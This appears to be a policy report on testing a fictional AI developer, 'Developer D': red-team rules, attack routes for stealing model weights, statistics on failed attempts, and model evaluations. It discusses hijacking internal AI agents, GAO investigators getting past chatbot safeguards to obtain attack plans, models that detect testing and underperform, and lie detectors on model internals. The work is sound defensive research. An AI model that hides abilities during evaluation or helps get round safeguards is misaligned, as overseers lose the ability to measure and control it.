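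Both sides may also use AI agents. The testers' agents can try thousands of attacks overnight. Written instructions aren't enough to keep them out of suppliers' networks, so a firewall outside their control should block every address that isn't on an approved list. The agents shouldn't run on Developer D's models through its ordinary service, because the company's staff could see the attack in their logs.

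Developer D's defensive agents may react within seconds by disabling accounts or shutting down servers. Testing this reaction is useful, but the control team needs a way to override the agents before they interrupt a training run. Other agents at the company may be able to search its documents and chats. If the control team stores the test plan there, an agent could reveal it to a defender who asks an innocent question about next month's work, so the team should keep the plan on separate laptops.

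### Rules of engagement for Developer D

The outline below is an invented example. DORA similarly requires a written plan that lists the flags, the permitted and forbidden methods, the expected attack routes and the measures to control risk.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Targets | Read a marker file stored beside the weights at each site; send a dummy weights file to the testers' server; trick an internal AI agent into fetching a marker file |
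| Permitted methods | Deceptive emails and calls, guessed or stolen passwords, software flaws, and entry to offices that Developer D controls |
| Forbidden methods | Threats, bribes, blackmail, floods of traffic, and destruction of equipment or data |
| Exclusions | Copying the real weights; changing training data, code or safeguards; other customers' data; suppliers that haven't consented; employees' homes and personal devices |
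| Testers' AI agents | They may contact only approved addresses. A person approves each attempt to exploit a flaw on a live system and can stop all the agents with one command |
| Stop conditions | A customer service or training run falters; real weights start to leave the company; a tester enters an excluded system; someone is in danger; the testers find a real intruder; anyone whose consent the test needs withdraws it |
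| Captured data | Testers keep only what they need to prove a finding, encrypt it and store it on one approved system. They give the control team a list of every compromised account. At the end they delete passwords and keys, remove their tools and hand over the remaining evidence |
| Emergency contacts | The head of the control team, the test director from CISA and the red team's manager are on call day and night. Any one of them can stop the test |

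Testers who enter a building should carry a sealed letter with the phone numbers of all three contacts, and the contacts should agree on a password so that a burglar can't use a forged letter. If the testers find a real intruder, they should preserve the evidence, let Developer D's incident team take over, and stop the mock attack because it could hide the real one.

Developer D must be able to stop the test without asking permission, but it could use this right to avoid embarrassment. The head of the control team should therefore explain each stop in writing within a day, and the final report should list the time lost. The test should resume only when both the control team and the test director agree.

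### A 13-week calendar

The earlier staffing plan gives Developer D eight penetration testers for six weeks. Six weeks is half the minimum duration DORA sets, so the testers will need leg-ups early.

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Officials notify the chief executive, who appoints a control team of five. Talks with the cloud supplier begin |
| 2 | Officials and the control team agree on the scope. The NSA's adviser starts to research likely attackers |
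| 3 | The auditors supply a first list of where the weights are. The control team prepares the dummy and marker files |
| 4 | The test director approves three scenarios and the rules of engagement. Everyone on call rehearses an emergency stop |
| 5 | The testers attack from outside, through the internet and deceptive emails |
| 6 | The outside attack continues. If the testers still have no access by Friday, the control team gives them an employee's login |
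| 7 | The testers play a disloyal researcher, starting with a real employee account and company laptop |
| 8 | They try to reach the weights in Developer D's own data centre and on its rented servers |
| 9 | They try to hijack an internal AI agent, and attack through a software supplier that has consented |
| 10 | They try to send out the dummy weights, then remove their tools |
| 11 | The control team tells the defenders. The testers deliver their findings |
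| 12 | Both sides replay the attack. The testers repeat the most serious attacks to check the fixes |
| 13 | Officials report to the minister before day 90, including what they couldn't test |

Two testers would need to stay for weeks 11 and 12, which adds four person-weeks to the earlier estimate. If the testers find a flaw that a real attacker could use immediately, they should tell the control team the same day rather than wait until those weeks. The company can fix it, and the testers can carry on as if it were still open. CBEST has a similar rule for serious flaws that the threat-intelligence provider finds.

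If testers discover in week 12 that the weights are easy to steal, Developer D may have to choose between delaying the release and going ahead with a known weakness, because some problems, such as a badly designed network, take months to fix. After the release, officials should arrange a full 12-week attack, because the short test leaves little time for the slow, quiet methods of an intelligence service.

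### How a test can go wrong

Suppose Developer D's head of security learns in week 3 that an attack will begin in week 5. He cancels old accounts, installs overdue updates and doubles the night shift. The testers fail, and the minister hears that the company is secure, although the test measured its security during an unusually good fortnight. The same problem arose at the nuclear plants that brought in extra guards. Some advance notice is unavoidable, because the control team has to prepare. To check whether anyone acted on it, the auditors can compare staffing, account closures and updates in weeks 3 to 10 with those in the previous six months.

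A narrow scope can be just as misleading. Developer D might offer its own data centre for testing but leave out the rented servers and the research network. If the testers failed to get into the data centre, they would still know nothing about the security of the rented servers, the research network or a spare copy stored there. Officials should ask for a written reason for each exclusion, as DORA does for a bank's critical functions, and list the exclusions on the first page of the report. CBEST requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has left out vulnerable systems to get a better result. Developer D's testers should have the same duty.

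The date may also leak after the attack has started. In week 7, for example, a member of the control team might warn a friend among the defenders, who then catches the testers within an hour. Developer D would then get credit in the report for quick detection, even though its alarms might normally have missed the testers. CBEST testers must also report suspected tip-offs, and the control team must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects a leak.

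If the defenders at Developer D were tipped off about the test, the test director should pause the attack and restart it later with a different scenario and new tools. The report should give the date of the leak and exclude later results on how quickly the defenders reacted, unless the director is confident that the defenders didn't expect the new attack. If the testers still reached the weights after a tip-off, this would count even more heavily against the company.

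The test will be harder to keep secret at Developer D than at a bank. Employees will see auditors asking for access logs and will know that a release is near, so many will guess that an attack is coming. The control team can't prevent this, but it can keep the date and methods secret. Future tests should start at times unrelated to a release.

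## Testing the developer's defences against theft and intrusion

A thief needs only one way to reach Developer D's weights, so the testers should try every kind of route. The table lists seven routes and what would count as success for each side. Officials should agree on these definitions of success with the control team before the attack starts. Otherwise the company may dismiss a serious break-in as minor, or the testers may exaggerate a small one.

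| Route | What the testers check | The attacker succeeds by | The defender succeeds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing systems | Websites, forums, remote-access services and the public model service | Gaining control of an internal system | Blocking the attempt, or cutting the testers off before they reach a second system |
| Outside software suppliers | What each supplier's product can read or change inside the company | Reaching messages, code or passwords through a supplier's connection | Confining the intruder to that one product |
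| Staff accounts | Passwords, security keys, helpdesk resets and contractors' access | Opening restricted files with someone else's login | Refusing the login, or cancelling it before the testers open anything restricted |
| Insiders | What one researcher or administrator can do alone | Reading a marker file without a second person's approval | Refusing the request and asking the employee about it |
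| Premises | Doors, visitor checks, meeting rooms and unattended computers | Leaving a harmless marker device in a restricted room | Stopping the visitor, or finding the device before any sensitive meeting |
| Data centres and hardware | Entry, deliveries, repairs and disposal of old disks | Handling a machine that runs the model without an escort | Stopping the tester at the door, or noticing the change to the machine |
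| Places that store or run the weights | Storage, training cluster, customer-facing servers and backups | Sending the dummy weights out of the company | Stopping the transfer before a useful amount has left |

Many attacks will end somewhere between these outcomes. If the testers open a restricted file and the defenders cut them off ten minutes later, the report should record both facts.

### Internet-facing systems

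In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They started from the company's public developer forum and spent less than $3,000 on AI services. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

Three people worked for three days. Excluding their wages, those nine person-days are well within RAND's limits for an SL2 attack. The researchers didn't reach the weights, so the case doesn't disprove any claim about RAND's levels for weights. But it shows that a small team with little money could get at a leading developer's code. Testers can easily leave out a forum because it seems to have nothing to do with the model.

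Developer D's testers should therefore begin with their own search for everything the company exposes to the internet, then compare the results with the company's list. They should report any system missing from the list, even if they find no other problem with it, because probably nobody is keeping that system updated.

### Outside software suppliers

Cathedral, a start-up a few months old, recently tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, its researchers spent a few days trying to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to get in through flaws in business software supplied by other companies.

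Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and the Washington Post published the story on 26 October. Anthropic agrees that Cathedral got in, but the two companies disagree about how much that matters.

| Question | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did Cathedral reach? | Meeting transcripts, pay and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with contact details of some customers and partners; no customer chats, code or weights |
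| How serious was it? | Flaws in ordinary office software can compromise even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
| Did Cathedral follow the rules? | It kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice | It broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity |

Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic took the affected services offline and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed their fixes. Anthropic says it has no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

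Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic wants customers to trust it, and Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Post. Infobae reports that he considered the discovery a big one and thought Anthropic could have done much better, though he also called outside software a huge problem for any company.

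Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach the weights, but officials can't tell whether Anthropic's defences prevented it. Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it accessed, and the published accounts don't mention any attempt on the weights. The messages about advanced models also matter, because employees may discuss secret training techniques in them.

Developer D has 150 software suppliers, far too many to attack in six weeks. The auditors should rank them by what their products can reach inside the company, so that a program with access to every employee's messages ranks well above the canteen's ordering system. The testers can then concentrate on the top ten or so.

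If a supplier won't consent to an attack on its own servers, Developer D can give the testers the same access that the supplier's product has. The testers then act as though a criminal had already taken over the supplier, and see what they can do with that access. This shows how much damage a break-in at the supplier would do, though not how hard the supplier is to break into. Developer D can limit the damage by cutting the product's permissions.

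### Staff accounts and insiders

A disloyal employee and an outsider with a stolen password may use the same account, but different defences stop them. A security key, a small device that employees plug in when they log in, can stop the outsider but not the employee who owns the key.

Tests of accounts should cover contractors as well as employees. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to some of the company's models, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary. They could use the models, including Mythos Preview, which was then among Anthropic's most capable, but did not get the weights. A test that covered only Developer D's 4,000 employees would miss this sort of access.

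Testers who play a disloyal researcher should try to move ordinary research documents to a personal account, as well as trying to steal the weights, because a company may not notice such transfers for months. In an older case, prosecutors in March 2024 accused a Google engineer of moving more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022. Investigators said Google first noticed the transfers in December 2023, according to CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

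Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge to make him seem to be at work while he was in China, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. With the company's permission, one of Developer D's testers could scan a colleague's badge at the office while that colleague logged in from another city, to see whether anyone noticed the contradiction.

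Testers cannot measure how many employees would take a bribe, because the rules of engagement forbid bribes and threats. They can only assume that an employee has already been bribed or coerced and find out what that person could do. Officials should also ask Developer D to count the people who could copy the weights without help, including administrators at the cloud supplier, because the company depends on the honesty of every one of them.

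### Offices and meeting rooms

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company called the FBI, which arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, code or customer data.

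Prosecutors say the recorder had been in place for about two days. They also say the engineer used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations, and came back on 5 October to look behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended. OpenAI says it has evidence that he intended to plant more.

The allegations remain unproven. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities have not publicly established any foreign government's involvement. Clayton, the chair of the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he warned about espionage, but Asianet Newsable reports that he did not call it state-sponsored.

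The case shows some gaps that a test could look for. Prosecutors say the engineer was not authorised to enter the room. The room also had no security camera when he allegedly planted the device, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Finding a recorder within two days is a good result, but luck may have helped, as it did with the unattended bag. The public also hears only about devices that someone finds, so the case is little evidence of how often companies miss them.

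At Developer D, a tester with an ordinary badge could try to leave dummy devices in three restricted rooms. The devices must not be able to record anything, since secretly recording staff could be a crime. Officials would learn whether anyone challenged the tester and how many days passed before someone found each device.

### Data centres and stored weights

Developer D can let the testers try to enter its own data centre. They would check whether guards verify visitors, whether repair staff work alone, and whether old disks leave the building unerased.

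Someone can also tamper with hardware before it reaches the developer. A penetration test is a poor way to discover this, because finding a tampered chip may require a laboratory. The auditors should instead trace a sample of machines from the factory to the rack and check who had custody at each stage.

For the weights themselves, Anthropic's list of controls is a useful starting point. The company published it in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The list has ten controls, according to rud.is, and the testers could try to get round each one at Developer D. For example:

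- If two people must approve access to the weights, can one person with two accounts do it alone?
- If administrators must log in to the cloud again every hour, does an old session really stop working?
- If only approved programs can run near the weights, who can add a program to the list?
- If the company limits how fast data can leave, does the limit apply to every connection?

Limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights can give the defenders a lot more time. Suppose Developer D's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 18 days. The testers should check that they can't get round the limit by using several connections at once or by physically removing a disk.

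Testers who extract only an encrypted copy of the weights should record a partial success, because a spy could keep the file in the hope of decrypting it later. The weights may be worth much less by then, so the theft of an encrypted copy is a smaller loss than the theft of a readable one. The NSA warned in December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread.

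### How secure OpenAI and Anthropic are

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). In its reply, Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state attackers. OpenAI stressed that it has many layers of protection, Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports.

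The accounts of the story leave out who carried out the assessments, when they did so, and whether anyone attacked a live system. An assessor might write "SL3" after reading documents for a week or after trying to break in for three months, and the rating would mean very different things. "At or just below" is also vague. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary disloyal employees, so a company just below it may fail to stop one of these.

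Anthropic's August report is stronger evidence, because companies rarely exaggerate their weaknesses in public. It uses a different scale, the company's own safety standard, which is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to rud.is, the report explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers.

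This fits the December ratings fairly well and may explain the word "fully" in Rosen's remark. RAND's SL3 includes defence against insiders, and Anthropic excludes some of them. The size of the gap depends on who counts as "sophisticated". It is small if the word covers only trained spies, but if the word covers anyone with lasting access to the machines that run the model, it could include many employees of cloud suppliers.

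Anthropic has also called for stronger security than it claims to have achieved. Its safety policy's recommendations for the whole industry include SL4, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to the August report, the problem will get harder because new data centres vary in security and AI is improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive, the report says, as companies close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

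SL3 is a plausible estimate for the two leading companies, but a minister should not assume that Developer D is at the same level, because nobody has published an assessment of a company like it.

### What 20 failed attacks prove

If the testers make 20 attempts to reach the weights and all of them fail, the chance of success could still be well above zero.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume for now that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest *p* that fits the result reasonably well, statisticians commonly look for the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

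(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 14% per attempt. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out a rate of 10%.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries will get in at least once about 64% of the time. Yet about 36% of companies with defences that weak would get a perfect result in a test of 20 attempts.

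| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance that an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

Officials should not pool attempts on different routes. If the testers spread 20 attempts evenly over four routes, they have made five on each, and the upper bound for each route is 45%.

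Showing that Developer D is secure against a leading state would take far more testing, because RAND thinks such a state could run more than 100 operations of the SL4 class a year. To keep the yearly chance of theft below 5% against 100 independent attempts, Developer D would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 0.05% or less. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 5,800 failed attempts, each as good as a major state operation, which no government could afford.

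AI is also reducing the effort each attempt takes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and an 87% chance in 200.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, but real attacks have a lot in common. If the testers send 20 similar deceptive emails and one filter blocks them all, they have learned little more than they would have from one email. They have also learned almost nothing about whether a phone call to the helpdesk would succeed.

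Suppose an expert estimates that an attack on Developer D has a 5% chance of success. The expert may mean that each attempt has an independent 5% chance, in which case there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed. Or the expert may mean that there is a 5% chance that the developer has one large hole that would let every attempt in. The chance of success over 20 attempts would then still be 5%, because if the first failed, so would the rest. Officials should therefore ask what could make an attempt fail and whether it would stop the others too.

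Attackers also learn from failure. The start-up Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic without success, then changed its approach and got in within 12 hours. The failed attempts alone might have suggested that Anthropic was hard to break into. Defenders learn too, and may block a method after seeing it once.

An attacker may also spread its efforts over several companies. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's chatbot to attack roughly 30 organisations. Only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, but a spy who would settle for any developer's frontier model may need only one success. If several developers use the same flawed product, an attacker who finds the flaw could break into all of them.

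Officials should therefore treat the 14% bound as a warning against overconfidence and shouldn't quote it as Developer D's actual risk. They will learn more from 20 attempts that use different methods, starting points and people than from 200 repetitions of the same attempt. The final report should list the distinct methods tried on each route and the help the control team gave with each method.

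### Time to detection and response

Preventing every intrusion is probably impossible, so Developer D also needs to catch intruders before they reach anything valuable. Four cases show how much detection times vary.

| Case | How long before the company noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Files allegedly taken from Google | About 19 months | The engineer resigned within weeks; the FBI later arrested him |
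| Contractors' access to Anthropic's models | They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks | Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it |
| Recorder allegedly planted at OpenAI | About two days | The FBI made an arrest nine days later |
| Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic | Not published; monitoring flagged some activity before Cathedral reported it | Anthropic cut off access the same day |

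Anthropic responded quickly in the contractors' case, but the contractors had already had two weeks. In Cathedral's case, the alarms worked at least partly, but the intruders still had time to read pay data and meeting transcripts.

The testers should record when they start, when the first alarm sounds, when a person looks at it, when the defenders cut off access, and when the testers reach their target. Suppose they enter Developer D's network at 9 a.m. on Monday and set off an alarm at 11. They reach their target, a marker file, at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and the defenders cut them off at 6 that evening. The alarm sounded within two hours, which is good, but nobody acted on it until the next day, so the defenders cut off access eight hours too late. Developer D needs someone on duty at night with permission to shut down an account, because more alarms wouldn't speed up the response.

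Real intruders can be much quicker. The political opinion newsletter amuseonx says Microsoft reported that a China-aligned group attacked hundreds of organisations through a software supplier, in some cases gaining high-level access to their cloud systems in under three hours. A team that reviews its alarms only once each morning would be too late to stop an intrusion that fast.

Speed is easier to measure than the chance of a break-in, because even a successful attack provides useful data.

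### A six-week test against a state with years

Eight testers working for six weeks can't certify that Developer D would withstand a state willing to spend years on the attack. Besides having more staff and money, a state can get an agent hired as a junior engineer and wait for a promotion. It can also save an unknown software flaw for the right moment, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) describes a large group of Chinese hacking teams that specialise in keeping long-term access to systems without detection.

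Giving the testers a leg-up, such as an administrator's account, makes up some of the difference. If they then reach the weights within a day, the company is vulnerable to anyone who can get such an account. If they fail, a state with better tools might still succeed, so a short test can prove that a company is below SL4 but not that it has reached it.

A design review can help with the part that testing can't reach. Security engineers study how the company has built its systems and look for ways in which the design could fail, without having to break in. At Developer D, they would take four steps:

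1. They map every copy of the weights and every person, program and cable that can reach it.
2. They assume that one barrier has failed, for example because a spy has an administrator's password, and check what still stands between the spy and the weights.
3. They repeat this for each barrier and look for a single person or system that could defeat several at once.
4. They give the testers a list of the weakest points to attack.

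Suppose Developer D requires two people to approve any copying of the weights. The testers try for six weeks to get round the rule and fail. The reviewers read the code and notice that the administrator of the approval system can add a second approver without telling anyone. A state could recruit or impersonate that administrator, but the testers might never have had the account they needed to find the problem.

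A review can sometimes rule out a whole class of attack. If the servers that hold the weights have no connection to the internet, nobody can send the weights out over it, however long they try. But reviewers rely on the plans, which may omit a temporary cable that an engineer added and forgot, so the testers should check the most important claims on the real systems. Neither reviewers nor testers are likely to find a flaw that only a foreign intelligence service knows about.

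Reviewers also need information that companies keep from the public. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of its ten controls and did not say which six, according to rud.is. Companies have good reasons not to publish a list of their weaknesses, but the government's reviewers should see Developer D's full list.

The testers may well recommend changes that the company doesn't want to make. Rosen says that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

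*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of compliance scheme. Only the one that Congress would make compulsory includes independent government penetration tests. It combines them with audits and in-person inspections, and is explicitly meant to stop nation-state attackers. The two voluntary schemes rely on regular scans for known flaws and on private audits, which are cheaper but much less likely to reveal what a determined spy could do.

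Even under a compulsory scheme, officials could conclude from a clean result only that eight testers failed to reach Developer D's weights in six weeks by the listed methods, and that reviewers found no single person or system able to release them. These findings would not justify calling the company safe from a foreign intelligence service.

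## Testing the models and their safeguards

The penetration test shows how easily someone could steal Developer D's new model. Officials need separate evaluations to find out what a thief could do with the model and whether an ordinary customer could do the same things despite the safeguards.

### The five steps of an evaluation

Officials start by choosing a risk and turning it into a question that a test can answer, such as "Can the model take over a small company's network without human help?" A question like "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague to test.

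Testers then need the right version of the model for each test. To measure what the model can do, they need a version with its safeguards removed or reduced, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. To measure the safeguards, they need the version customers will get, with the same filters and monitoring. If Developer D supplied only the customer version, testers might report that the model couldn't plan a cyberattack when it had only refused to.

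The next step is to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model usually does better with clear instructions, suitable software tools and a large budget of tokens. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks. Without the limit it solved the task on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

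A model may also detect that it is being tested and score below its ability. Testers can check for this by training the model a little further on similar tasks. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably already had the ability.

The testers then run each test many times, because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Finally, they compare the results with a threshold. They should write the threshold down before they see any results, or they will be tempted to set it just above the model's score.

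### What each level of access permits

Testers can learn more from a model if they can inspect its internals, but developers worry about exposing their trade secrets. The table lists the levels of access from least to most.

| Access | What testers can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to the customer version | Attack the safeguards as a customer would | Tell whether a refusal hides an ability |
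| Queries to a version with reduced safeguards | Measure dangerous capabilities | See how the model reached an answer |
| Word probabilities | See which other answers the model nearly gave | See the earlier stages of the calculation |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer | Look for signs that the model is lying or holding back | Change the model |
| Further training through the developer's own service | Find out whether practice reveals a hidden ability | Examine the model outside the developer's systems |
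| Weights | All of the above, on an isolated computer | Learn how the company trained the model, unless they also get its training data and records |

Specialists call access to only a model's answers "black-box" and access to all its internal activations "white-box". The best recent evidence on how much access and other resources testers need comes from Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They built small programs to do three auditing jobs, then varied each program's size, its number of queries and how much of the model it could access.

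| Auditing job | Models tested | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Slight | Large, if the auditing program was big enough |
| Catch a developer who passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Large; with answers alone, the program did no better than a coin toss | Useful up to about 100 queries per model |
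| Spot a language model's lies | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Large for the internal layer nearest the output, then almost nothing | Large without internal access, modest with it |

The lie-detection results are the most relevant to Developer D. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 examples but no access to the internal layers, the detectors averaged 0.90. With access to one layer, they reached 0.92 on 100 examples and 0.98 on 3,000. A developer that refuses to open the whole model could therefore offer access to one layer and keep most of the benefit of full access.

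However, the detectors did poorly on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance on one kind of lie. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. Officials shouldn't treat a clean result from a lie detector as proof that a model is honest.

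Goyal and colleagues did not test what auditors gain from the weights or the training data, and the first two jobs involved tiny models. They mention an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that full access is worth having when officials suspect that a model is concealing something.

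Developer D's testers can probably measure cyber capability using only queries to a version of the model with reduced safeguards, since they can see whether it breaks into the mock network. They should also ask for access to internal activations, in case the scores look suspiciously low. If they need the weights, they should work in a locked room at the company, on computers with no outside connection.

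### The UK network range

AISI has published one of the most detailed public tests of a model's ability to attack a network. It built a mock corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across the ten runs, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs.

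The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten runs are too few to be sure. The usual way to express the doubt is a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the bottom of the interval is the success rate *p* at which a model would get 3 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the top is the rate at which it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 7%

P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 65%

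| Model | Complete takeovers | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 26% and 65%, so both could have the same true success rate, such as 45%, though the overlap doesn't prove that they do. If they did, and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the newer version would get six or more of the nine by luck about 18% of the time, which is too often to rule luck out.

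AISI's second mock network, "Cooling Tower", is also evidence that the newer version is better. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier version never did. On "The Last Ones" alone, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

Officials don't need such precision to conclude that the model can take over this network, because a single success shows that. Attackers can also retry, so even if the earlier version's true rate were only 7%, ten runs would give them about an even chance of at least one takeover. But a threshold such as "succeeds more than half the time" would be almost useless with ten runs, since either version could fall on either side of it.

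The test is also easier than a real attack because the mock network has no active defenders, the model starts with access to it, and nothing happens when the model triggers an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but is unsure whether it can attack well-defended ones. However, scores were still rising when AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

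A good test can also become too easy within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend. AISI is now adding active defences to its mock networks.

### The GAO's test of public chatbots

AISI's network tests measure models' abilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) instead tested whether it could bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It did so without the developers' knowledge, so they could not prepare.

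The GAO chose the four chatbots because they were widely used, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bombing and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators then tried to get a usable plan from each.

All four chatbots resisted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They checked it with experts and through their own research, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". The GAO published the report on 18 November but withheld the prompts, the methods and the names of the chatbots behind each result.

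Anthropic pointed out that the GAO had not measured what its investigators could have found without a chatbot. The GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said it had not set out to measure this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the chatbots. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. It also said that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, generally refused more of the same requests, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

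The small number of trials barely weakens the main finding, since one success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard. The missing comparison is a bigger weakness, because the investigators might have found much of the same information with a search engine. In a better test, one group of volunteers would use a chatbot and a similar group would use only the ordinary internet. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

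One company told the GAO that about a third of its answers to more than 300 prompts were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Kevin Walsh of the GAO replied that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted. If Developer D claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, officials should ask how long a determined person needs to find one that it answers.

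The companies' monitoring also produced mixed results. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the test had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. A test of Developer D's safeguards should therefore also record whether anyone at the company notices the attack, and how quickly.

### The US framework of August 2026

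The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in early August, by the deadline in Executive Order 14409. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are voluntary and concern a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The administration has not published the framework, so most of what the public knows comes from the order and press reports.

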